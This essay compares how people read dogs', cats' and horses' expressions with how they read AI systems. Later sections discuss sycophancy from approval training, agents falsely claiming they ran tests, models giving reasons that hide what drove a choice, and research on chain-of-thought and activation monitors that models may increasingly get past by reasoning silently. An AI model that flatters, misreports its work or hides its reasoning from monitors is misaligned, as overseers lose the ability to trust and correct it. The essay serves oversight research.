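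Experience with dogs helps people recognise fear more than happiness. Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012), in *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, showed 2,163 people videos of dogs that a panel of dog professionals had classed as happy or fearful. Every group recognised 90–93% of the happy dogs. But people with little experience recognised only 35% of the fearful dogs, compared with 60% for owners and 72% for people who worked with dogs. More experienced people also looked at more parts of the dog, especially the ears.

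Professionals might have agreed with the panel just because they had learned the same rules. To check this, Wan and colleagues left out everyone who had read about dogs' body language or had someone explain it to them. Among the remaining 630 people, those with more experience still recognised fear better.

Owning a dog doesn't improve people's ability to read dogs as reliably as working with many dogs does. In Meints and colleagues' study, ownership made no difference to how well parents or children read dogs. In *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019) found that adults who grew up in Europe read dogs' faces better than adults who grew up in Muslim countries, where people less often treat dogs as family. Among the Europeans, owners had no clear advantage over non-owners. However, the Europeans were also better at reading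 the human faces in the test, all of which were white, so general familiarity with dogs may not explain the whole difference.

Faunalytics reports that in the first study of Oliver, people with more experience of dogs were less likely to notice when he was in an unpleasant situation. South Seattle Emerald reports that they rated him happier in general. Both reports may describe the same effect. People who like dogs and have mostly seen contented ones may expect any dog to be contented, which would raise their ratings of both happy and unhappy dogs.

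Most of these results are consistent once we consider how the researchers chose their pictures. Bloom, Wan and Törnqvist and their colleagues mostly used clear expressions or examples that experts had selected. Molinaro and Wynne filmed ordinary moments and chose them by situation, regardless of the dog's expression. People seem to be fairly good at reading a strong expression and poor at reading a slight one, and practice helps most with fear, which beginners often miss.

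There is less evidence that familiarity makes people overconfident. Wan and colleagues found that more experienced people were more confident, but with fearful dogs they were also more accurate, so their added confidence was justified. With happy dogs, confidence rose slightly with experience while accuracy did not, but accuracy had little room to improve. *What Is Written on a Dog's Face?* found that most owners overestimated how expressive their dogs were, and about 20% underestimated it. But the dogs may have been more expressive at home than in the test.

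### Familiarity with AI systems

Frequent use of an AI system may change what people believe about it without making those beliefs more accurate. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 people in the United States. About two-thirds thought that ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more to it. Nobody knows whether these beliefs are wrong. The correlation may also arise because people who already thought ChatGPT had a mind were keener to use it.

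There is some evidence that familiarity affects how people see AI, but it doesn't show that regular users trust AI too much. Regular use might instead make people more cautious, though that probably depends on whether they find the mistakes. A dog trainer who misreads fear may get bitten, while an owner who wrongly thinks the dog is sorry may never find out. Similarly, a programmer who runs an agent's code soon learns if it fails, but someone who asks a model to summarize reports and never opens them can use it every day for a year and learn very little about its accuracy.

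A user can get this feedback deliberately by writing down how confident she is in an agent's work before she checks it. Suppose she marks 50 of the agent's fixes as "90% likely to work", then tests them all and finds that 35 work. Her confidence was 20 percentage points too high, and she should test more of the fixes she would otherwise have accepted. She should keep separate records for different kinds of work and start new ones when she switches models, since the old records may no longer apply.

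## When selection favours expressions that please people

People misread dogs and AI systems partly because they expect an expression to mean what it would mean in a person. People also choose which dogs to take home and which AI answers to reward, and over time those choices can change the expressions.

Suppose visitors to a dog shelter like dogs that tilt their heads, and choose them without checking whether they are friendly. At first, mostly friendly dogs do this, so the tilt helps visitors identify them. If the habit is partly inherited and the chosen dogs have more puppies, it will spread among unfriendly dogs too. Eventually nearly every dog tilts its head, and visitors can no longer use the tilt to tell which dogs are friendly, though they may find it just as charming. Rewards can have the same effect within one animal's life if people give them for the expression without checking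 whether the animal is friendly.

### What keeps a signal honest

An animal could often gain by exaggerating, so biologists have had to explain why any signals are reliable. One explanation is that both sides want the same thing. A guide dog gains nothing by stopping for an imaginary car, unless someone rewards it for each stop.

Where interests differ, a signal can stay reliable if faking it does the faker more harm than good. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an early version of this idea, the handicap principle, in 1975. Suppose food is worth 10 units to a hungry cat and 2 units to one that has just eaten, and crying takes 4 units of effort. The hungry cat gains 6 by crying and the other would lose 2, so only the hungry cat cries. If crying takes only 1 unit of effort, both cats gain by it, and their owner can't tell which one is hungry.

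An honest cry doesn't have to take much effort, however. Suppose crying still takes only 1 unit, but the owner looks in the bowl first and adds food only if it is empty. A cat with a full bowl now loses 1 by crying, while a hungry cat with an empty bowl gains 9. The owner's check makes the cry reliable again, and the hungry cat spends less effort than it did when crying was hard.

### The cry in a cat's purr

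Some cats beg with a purr that people find hard to ignore. For *The cry embedded within the purr*, McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009) recorded purrs from ten cats, some made while seeking food and some in other situations. They played the purrs at equal volume to 50 people, who judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. People who had never owned a cat also heard the difference.

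*A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) reports that the food-seeking purrs contained an extra sound at 220–520 Hz, similar in pitch to a baby's cry. When the researchers removed only that sound, listeners found the purrs less urgent, though no more pleasant. This is good evidence that the cry makes the purr sound urgent, but the experiment did not measure whether the cry gets a cat fed sooner.

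Cats may learn the cry. McComb told reporters that cats learn to exaggerate it because their owners respond, and the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that they use this purr only with people they know well. Not all cats use it, according to National Geographic's *Cats Use "Irresistible" Purr-Whine to Get Their Way*. Researchers could help separate learning from inheritance by studying kittens that people raised away from their mothers.

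The purr may be honest. The cats were seeking food when they made it, so an owner who concluded that the cat wanted food would have been right. But a cat can want food without needing it, and the recordings can't show whether cats that cry more are hungrier. If an owner responds to every cry, even a well-fed cat has a reason to cry.

### Raised eyebrows in shelter dogs

Dogs can raise the inner ends of their eyebrows, which makes their eyes look bigger and resembles what people do when sad. In *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) tested whether this helps dogs find homes. They filmed dogs at four British shelters for two minutes each while a stranger stood at the kennel, and recorded how many days each dog waited for a home.

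Among the 27 dogs in the analysis, those that raised their eyebrows more often were adopted sooner. Waller and colleagues' fitted curve predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raised its eyebrows five times, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen. Dogs that spent more time wagging their tails waited longer, although most people would take wagging as a sign of friendliness.

The researchers tested a dozen possible predictors, and note that none would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for running so many tests. They also suggest that the eyebrow movement may be unrelated to how good a pet a dog will be. If so, adopters are doing what the visitors in the head-tilting example did, but nobody checked on these dogs after adoption to find out.

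Adopters may also have been responding to the eye movements that accompany raised eyebrows, and so have preferred dogs that looked around more or that looked at them. Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, trained 21 dogs to wait in front of a large box for food or a toy. In some trials a person inside handed over the reward, and in others a machine delivered it. The dogs raised their eyebrows more often when nobody was in the box, and only 6% of the raises came without an eye movement.

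An earlier experiment had found that dogs raise their eyebrows more when a person faces them than when she turns away, which suggested that they were communicating. Bremhorst and colleagues point out that the dogs may just have been moving their eyes differently. If so, the movement would be a cue by the definitions used here. Selection could still favour it, because people can reward a dog for a movement it makes only in order to see.

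### Whether people gave dogs the muscle

In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) made the stronger claim that human preferences had changed the anatomy of dogs' faces. They dissected six dogs and four grey wolves. A small muscle that raises the inner eyebrow was well developed in the dogs, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon in its place. The paper's summary describes the muscle as "uniformly present in dogs", although the detailed results list it as missing in one of the six, a husky.

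They also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each. The median dog raised its eyebrows ten times and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. But most of the dogs were Staffordshire bull terriers alone in kennels, while the wolves lived in groups in animal parks, so the two groups differed in living conditions as well as species.

The anatomical argument depends on the ancestors of dogs having had faces like those of modern grey wolves. This is doubtful because other wild relatives of dogs also have the muscle. *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports it in coyotes and cites earlier work that found it in African wild dogs. *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports it in four South American species, including the maned wolf.

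| Animals | Number dissected | Number with a separate eyebrow muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 6 | 5 |
| Grey wolves | 4 | 0 |
| Coyotes | 10 | 10 |
| Four South American species | 12 | 12 |

The South American species separated from the line leading to dogs and wolves about 9 to 10 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that a common ancestor had the muscle, dogs kept it, and grey wolves lost most of it. But the evidence for this loss comes from only four wolves, two of them from Michigan, where wolves have interbred with related species.

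People may still have affected how dogs use the muscle. De Souza‐Junior and colleagues describe a study that found more fast-twitch fibres, which suit quick movements, in dogs' faces than in wolves'. *Differences in dogs’ and wolves’ human-directed greeting behaviour* (Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 dogs and 11 wolves, all hand-raised and kept in similar conditions. The dogs raised their eyebrows for longer when greeting people, but people also greeted the dogs with more positive expressions, which may have influenced the animals' behaviour. People may plausibly have preferred the expression, but there is now little reason to think that their preference created the muscle.

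Breeding dogs for their looks may also have made them harder to read. Hobkirk and Twiss (2024), in *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, recorded facial movements in wolves and rescue dogs and used a statistical model to predict which of nine emotional states each animal was in. The model correctly classified 71% of the wolves' expressions and 65% of the dogs', but only 6% of the dogs' fearful ones. It often confused negative states with friendliness.

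Hobkirk and Twiss attribute this to short muzzles and floppy ears. Dogs with fully or partly floppy ears accounted for 84% of the errors, but that figure means little unless we know how common such ears were in the sample. The researchers also had to judge the animals' emotions from the situation and the rest of their behaviour. Still, this is a second way people's preferences can make a face less informative. Breeders can favour a face for its shape and, without noticing, lose some of the movements that others could have read.

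### A dog's gaze and its owner's hormones

A dog's gaze might please people by raising their oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. In 2015, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent half an hour together. It rose in dogs that gazed at their owners for a long time, and in those dogs' owners. It did not rise in 11 hand-raised wolves or their owners. The researchers proposed that dogs and humans had evolved a loop in which a dog's gaze raises the owner's oxytocin and makes the owner more affectionate, which raises the dog's oxytocin and makes it gaze more.

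The comparison with wolves turned out to be weak. In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between dogs and wolves in how gaze related to oxytocin. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but 55% of the wolf owners, and oxytocin rose in women with either animal but not in men. Even if gaze had the same effect in wolves as in dogs, a sample of 11 wolves would fail to show it 71% of the time.

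A fairer comparison suggests that life as a pet plays a larger role. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) tested 10 wolves and 11 dogs that people had raised in the same way and kept in packs, along with 10 pet dogs. More physical contact was associated with more oxytocin only when pet dogs were with their owners.

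Other results are mixed. *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner* (Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues, 2017), a later experiment on Japanese breeds, again found that giving dogs oxytocin made them gaze more. But Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, found no overall rise in oxytocin in 20 dogs or their owners after cuddling, and warned that journals may favour positive findings. A trial with 26 dogs, *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions*, found no substantial change in oxytocin either.

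Research on oxytocin in people gives further reason for caution. A well-known early study found that a nasal spray of the hormone made people more trusting. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies failed to reproduce this, and in 2020 a large replication by a team that included the original study's senior author concluded that the simple claim no longer held.

An owner who enjoys a dog's gaze may also misread what the dog feels. *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not* reports on 22 owners whose heart activity did not detectably change when their dogs looked at them. The dogs' heart activity suggested that they were less relaxed when looking at their owners than when looking at strangers. The dogs could move around freely, which might explain the difference. If movement doesn't explain it, some of the gazes that owners take as affection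 may come from uneasy dogs.

### Training on approval

AI developers select expressions much faster than dog breeders can. In one common method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. When people can't check an answer, they have to judge it partly by its length, tone and apparent confidence.

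Suppose raters approve of 80% of answers that admit doubt, and of every confident answer unless they notice that it is wrong. If they notice a quarter of the mistakes, a confident answer with a 60% chance of being right will win approval 90% of the time, so the model does better by hiding its doubt. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is above 20%. If the raters noticed every mistake, sounding confident would win more approval only above 80%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how careful checking makes false confidence less rewarding, just as looking in the bowl does for a false cry.

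Real users can also prefer a bad answer to an honest one. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people rated wrong answers above refusals. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the rewards that had limited flattery.

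### Warmer and less accurate

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether a friendly tone is harmless if the facts stay the same. They trained five language models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions, which appear in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required caring language, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the style of a trusted friend, with every factual detail unchanged.

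The trained models nevertheless made more mistakes. In their announcement of the published study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported that accuracy fell by up to 30% and that the warmer models were 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs. For example, most models will say that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax. A warmer model instead called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

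The Decoder describes two checks on whether any extra training, not just training for warmth, might have damaged the models. The warmer models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers trained two models to be colder instead, those models were at least as reliable as before. Prompting a model to be warm, without the extra training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

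These results should worry developers because a standard test could miss the problem. They don't show that approval caused it, since the models learned from rewritten examples and weren't rewarded for pleasing users. They also don't show that warmth has to reduce accuracy. The rewriting combined several things, including validating people's feelings, which is close to agreeing with them. A model might have learned that a friend doesn't contradict you. Researchers could test this by training one model on warm answers that correct the user's mistakes, and another on equally warm answers to users who have made none.

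### Paying for accurate confidence

Confidence is easier to reward properly than warmth because a grader can compare it with the result. Suppose a model states a probability q that its answer is right, when the true probability is p. After checking the answer, the grader gives it a value of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and penalises the model by the square of the difference between that value and q. This is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. The expected penalty is

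p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on what the model states, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. If the grader used the plain difference instead of its square, the model would do best by exaggerating. The table shows both penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty, squared difference | Expected penalty, plain difference |
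|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared penalty also favours a model whose stated confidence distinguishes answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. Suppose half its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Stating 60% for all of them would be accurate on average, but the expected penalty would be 0.24, compared with 0.15 for stating each answer's actual chance.

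With the penalty alone, a model could escape any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for each correct answer closes this loophole. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with this combined reward and found that the models' stated confidence became more accurate with no loss in the accuracy of their answers.

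Developers can therefore train a model's expressed confidence to match its accuracy, at least where a grader knows the right answer. Nobody can grade advice about whether to change careers this way. Even where the method works, customers may choose a competing model that always sounds sure, which would again put developers under pressure to reward answers that sound confident.

### Choosing what to reward

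When an expression makes a claim that can be checked, the grader should check it before rewarding it. If a programming agent writes "I've tested this and it works", the grader should credit the statement only if the agent ran the tests and they passed. The grader should penalise a false report more than an admission that the agent hadn't run the tests, or the agent will still have a reason to bluff.

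Warmth involves no such claim, so a grader has nothing to check it against. Developers could leave it out of the score, but people who are ill or grieving may reasonably want a kind answer. One compromise is to score accuracy first and use warmth only to choose between equally accurate answers. The Oxford experiment suggests this might not be enough, because the models became less reliable even though its rewriting instructions also protected the facts. Training should also include conversations with people who are upset and mistaken, and reward kindness in those conversations only when the model corrects the mistake.

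## Checking outward signals against internal measures

A vet can't ask a horse why it is standing quietly with its ears back after an operation. It may be in pain, still drowsy, or uneasy in a strange stable. To tell these causes apart, researchers compare the animal's outward behavior with another measure that should change if their interpretation is right, such as its heart rate, hormone levels or choices. Researchers who study AI models do something similar when they compare what a model writes with what happens inside it.

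### Heart rate and hormones

Heart rate measures arousal, meaning how ready the body is for action, so researchers can't use it to tell fear from joy. A dog's heart beats faster when the dog is frightened, but also when it has just seen its lead. Cortisol, the hormone that rose in Myanmar's elephant calves during taming, also rises with exercise and excitement. Its level changes over the day too, so researchers need a baseline from the same animal at about the same hour.

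Heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats, is somewhat more specific. At rest, the parasympathetic nervous system slows the heart and makes these intervals vary. When the intervals become more even, this calming influence has probably weakened. But movement also weakens it, so it was hard to tell whether the dogs that gazed at their owners were uneasy or just active.

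### Scoring a horse's face

The Horse Grimace Scale is a way to score pain from a horse's face. For *Development of the Horse Grimace Scale (HGS) as a Pain Assessment Tool* (2014), Dalla Costa, Minero and colleagues filmed 40 stallions before and eight hours after routine castration. They also filmed six horses before and after an anaesthetic for a painless procedure, such as an X-ray.

An observer gives each of six features a score of 0, 1 or 2, so the highest possible total is 12. The features are ears held stiffly backward, tightened eyelids, tension above the eye, strained chewing muscles, a strained mouth with a pronounced chin, and strained nostrils. Five observers scored 126 photographs without knowing which were taken before the operation. The researchers had cropped each photograph to the head so the horse's posture could not influence the score.

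The observers agreed closely on the whole scale, reaching 0.92 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.97 for the ears and 0.58 for the nostrils. The observers were less accurate when they also judged whether each horse was in pain, getting it right 73.3% of the time. False alarms made up 17.0% of all their judgements, and misses 9.8%. If about half the photographs showed horses in pain, the observers saw pain in roughly a third of the horses that had none and missed it in a fifth of those that did.

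Agreement between observers is weak evidence of accuracy because they can share a mistake, as people did when they guessed which steps in a model's reasoning text mattered. The error rates are based on the observers' overall impressions, which drew on clinical experience. A fixed cut-off on the scale might produce lower or higher error rates.

Even "right" depends on the assumption that the castrated horses were in pain eight hours later and the other horses weren't. Scores rose after castration but not after an anaesthetic alone, which supports this assumption. However, all the horses had received a painkiller before the procedure, and a second dose six hours after castration didn't change the scores. A drop would have been good evidence that the scale measures pain. Without one, Dalla Costa and colleagues could not fully separate pain from distress. *Towards Machine Recognition of Facial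 Expressions of Pain in Horses* explains that researchers can calculate any pain scale's error rates only if they already know which animals are in pain.

The Horse Grimace Scale also misses some kinds of pain. *Horse Grimace Scale Does Not Detect Pain in Horses with Equine Gastric Ulcer Syndrome* found that it failed to detect pain from stomach ulcers, although agreement between observers was fairly good (0.75). *Poor Association between Facial Expression and Mild Lameness in Thoroughbred Trot-Up Examinations* found that facial expression was also a poor guide to mild lameness. Horses are prey animals and may hide pain, and some show it less than others because of their temperament, so a vet still has reason to examine a horse whose face looks relaxed.

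### Giving the animal an ambiguous choice

Researchers use judgement-bias tests to try to tell whether an animal's mood is good or bad from what it expects to happen. Suppose a trainer teaches a dog that a bowl on the left of a room always contains food and a bowl on the right never does. The dog learns to run to the left bowl and walk slowly to the right one. The trainer then puts a bowl in the middle. A dog that runs to it seems to expect food, and one that hangs back seems not to. Anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous things pessimistically, so researchers take hanging back as a sign of a bad mood.

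A dog might also be slow because it is old or tired. Researchers can allow for this by comparing its speed towards the middle bowl with its speed towards the other two:

pessimism = (time to middle − time to food bowl) / (time to empty bowl − time to food bowl)

If a dog takes 2 seconds to reach the food bowl, 8 to reach the empty one and 5 to reach the middle one, it scores 0.5, because 5 is halfway between 2 and 8. After a week in a kennel, it might take 3, 9 and 7.5 seconds. It is now slower to reach all three bowls, but tiredness alone doesn't explain why its score has risen to 0.75.

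The test has practical limits. The dog needs training first, and if the middle bowl is always empty, it will soon learn that too. Hunger can make the middle bowl more attractive. The test is also better at measuring a mood that lasts for days than a moment of alarm at a kerb.

### How several measures help

Combining measures helps most when their errors have different causes. A racing heart fits both fear and joy, and measuring cortisol as well may not help much to tell them apart, because cortisol also responds to arousal. A judgement-bias test would add more, because its result depends on whether the animal expects something good.

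Suppose 20 of the 100 horses in a hospital are in pain, and an observer makes errors at the rates estimated above. She will judge 16 of those 20 to be in pain, along with about 27 of the other 80, so a horse she picks out has a 37% chance of being in pain. Now suppose a camera identifies unusually inactive horses, which include 70% of those in pain and 20% of the rest. If inactivity is unrelated to the observer's mistakes, a horse picked out by both measures has a 67% chance of being in pain. But she may have misjudged many of the 27 because they were drowsy, which would also make them inactive. If 70% of the 27 were inactive, a horse picked out by both measures would still have a 37% chance of being in pain.

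Dalla Costa and colleagues' other measures were consistent with the facial scores. Horses with higher grimace scores also tended to score higher on a pain scale that vets completed in the stable. After castration, the horses spent about two and a half minutes of a 15-minute video exploring, grooming or being alert, compared with six minutes before the operation. All of these results could reflect distress as well as pain.

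*How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* describes an experiment that avoids some of the uncertainty. Researchers pressed on horses' lower forelegs with increasing force. Grimace scores rose, reaching as high as 7, while heart rate variability indicated that parasympathetic activity fell. Because the researchers controlled the pressure, they knew when to expect pain without inferring it from either measure.

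### A dog's pulse in the harness handle

A guide dog's handler can feel the dog swerve but not whether it is calm. The Engineer's *New system for monitoring health of guide dogs* describes a harness handle that researchers at North Carolina State University built to convey signs of the dog's state. A motor by the handler's thumb pulses in time with the dog's heart. Another by the little finger vibrates with its breathing, more strongly as the dog breathes faster. Sean Mealin, who led the work, is blind and has a guide dog. He hopes the handle will help handlers notice stress and perhaps heat exhaustion. Many people believe stress contributes to early retirement in guide dogs.

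When The Engineer reported on the prototype, the team had tested it only with simulated data. People could read the vibrations accurately, but the tests didn't show whether they would interpret a real dog's pulse correctly. Heart rate and breathing both rise when a dog climbs stairs, so one motor's signal doesn't always help explain the other's. The handler can supply some of the missing context because she knows whether they have just climbed stairs. If the dog's heart is racing after ten minutes of lying under a café table, she has more reason to worry.

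### Whether reasoning text reflects what drove the answer

A language model's reasoning text is also an outward sign. Researchers can test whether it is accurate by giving the model a hint, because they then know what drove its answer. Nobody can test a horse's facial expressions this way. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models that followed a hint usually didn't mention it in their reasoning.

That result may not apply to harder problems. Copying a hinted answer is easy enough that a model can do it without writing out steps, just as a person can do it without paper. But most people need paper to multiply 4,713 by 286. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, some of its reasoning must be in the text, where a reader can inspect it.

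That reassurance is weaker than it was a year ago. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). None of the earlier models tested had got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

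*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, separately reached a roughly similar estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes, and gave AISI's own estimate as 30. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

When a model can work without writing, fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning, though this ability doesn't show that it leaves reasoning out when it is free to write. The change has appeared at more than one company. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

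Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. One was better text prediction, which developers measure by perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely words a model seems to be choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to model design also improved this ability. Lower perplexity tends to make models more capable, so developers work hard to achieve it and are unlikely to stop just to keep reasoning readable.

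Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control the content of their reasoning text when told to. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this ability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the ability was low. By December, AISI found that newer models were better at it, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models explicitly instructed to control their reasoning text and gave no figures for ordinary use. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how far people can rely on the text.

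Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning text that carries more information about their output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning text had become less useful for monitoring, and the text improved in all three. However, reasoning text could also carry more information about the output by stating the answer early, without explaining it. Bakker and Anwar report that in other models their training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the training does more than encourage early answers.

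### Translating a model's activity into words

Researchers can also bypass what a model writes and look at the numbers that make up its internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for turning these numbers into English. It has two parts, both language models:

1. The verbalizer receives the numbers and writes a description of them.
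2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to work out the original numbers.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals, so nobody has to know in advance what the numbers mean. Anthropic has used the method to check models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it uncovered cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one.

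But a false description can still be good enough to recover the numbers. Suppose a model had only two patterns of activity, one for suspecting a test and one for planning a meal. If the verbalizer always described the test pattern as "a poem about rain" and the meal pattern as "a list of kings", the reconstructor could learn this code and recover both patterns perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the method on these grounds. Both parts start out as language models with some ordinary training, so such an arbitrary code is unlikely. Still, they might come to use words in a different sense than people do, as happened with "lack" for Gemma.

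Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with longer training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do but also contained more unsupported details. An auditor can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but a false claim about what the model intended is harder to catch.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions help answer questions an auditor might ask. They began with facts that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, seemed to recognise but couldn't report well. For example, when asked for the native language of the writer of an English essay, the model usually did better with descriptions of its own activity while reading the essay than with the essay itself, so the descriptions brought out information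 that its ordinary answers did not.

The results were less encouraging for explaining why the model had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran it again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A second model then tried to judge this from the verbalizer's description alone. Its performance improved early in the verbalizer's training, then leveled off. Changes that helped with most other tests, such as letting the verbalizer read more of Qwen's layers, didn't help here.

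Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activity may not contain the answer, because whether the square mattered depends on what Qwen would have done without it, and Qwen may not represent that anywhere. They cite another study in which these descriptions were no better than the ordinary transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

They also found some support for Šekrst and Geld's objection. As training went on, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. To reduce false claims, the researchers added a short final stage in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. This worked, but when they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely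 to be false.

Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activity into text. In December 2026, Lindsey judged such tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. That seems reasonable given the results with Qwen. If a description mentions faked records, an investigator can check for them, but the absence of such a description is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

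Agreement between different tools would help, as it does with horses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts at a model's intermediate layers by calculation instead of by training a model to write descriptions. If the lens and the verbalizer both pointed to a grader, that would be better evidence than agreement between two verbalizers trained in the same way, which might make the same errors.

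### Exact repetition without shared biology

A researcher can record every number inside a model, restore the model to exactly the same state, and run it again with one word of the prompt changed, which nobody can do with a horse. Dalla Costa and colleagues compared each horse with itself, but between the two recordings each horse had fasted for hours, been anaesthetised and had surgery, so they needed control horses to help separate the effects.

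Researchers can also test a tool by adding a known pattern to a model's activity. Bazzani and Mossing added patterns for 58 concepts to Qwen's activity and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. Like pressing on a horse's leg, this gives researchers a known cause to compare with the reading. It is only a partial test, because an added pattern may be stronger or simpler than one that arises by itself.

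Horse researchers had a better idea of where to start, because tightened eyes were already a known sign of pain in mice, rats and rabbits. Horses share much of their anatomy with these animals and with people, so it was reasonable to look for the same sign in horses. Such guesses can be wrong, as when a child takes a dog's bared teeth for a smile, but they narrow the search. Researchers have much less to go on when they see an unfamiliar pattern of numbers in a model, and the model's fluent English may lead them to assume it is more like people than it is.

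Horses also change slowly, so a scale that researchers tested on horses in 2014 should work about as well on horses born since. But a test of one model may not suit its successor. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify a writer's native language from an essay much better than Qwen could, so researchers would learn little from that test about whether a tool brings out hidden knowledge in Opus. They have to find new questions for the more capable model and recheck their tools.

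Most people who use an agent can't see its internal activity, but they can often repeat a task. Suppose a manager asks an agent to choose between two suppliers, and the files include a remark that the director likes the first one. The agent recommends that supplier and gives price as the reason. The manager can run the task several times with the remark and several times without it, starting fresh each time. If the agent picks the director's favourite in 9 of 10 runs with the remark and 3 of 10 without it, the remark probably influenced the choice, even if the agent cites only price every time.

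## How far the comparison with animals holds

A manager can run an AI agent twenty times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a horse. Researchers, including the NASA team that wanted vehicles to have something like reins, have nevertheless recommended animals as a model for machines for more than twenty years. Most argue from resemblances between the two, and few have tested whether thinking of a machine as an animal helps anyone work with it.

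### What the proposals rest on

*Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for research on trust between people and animals. It found only 22 relevant works, mostly about pets and riding, and few of them were mainly about trust. Twelve reported observations or experiments, and the other ten were theoretical.

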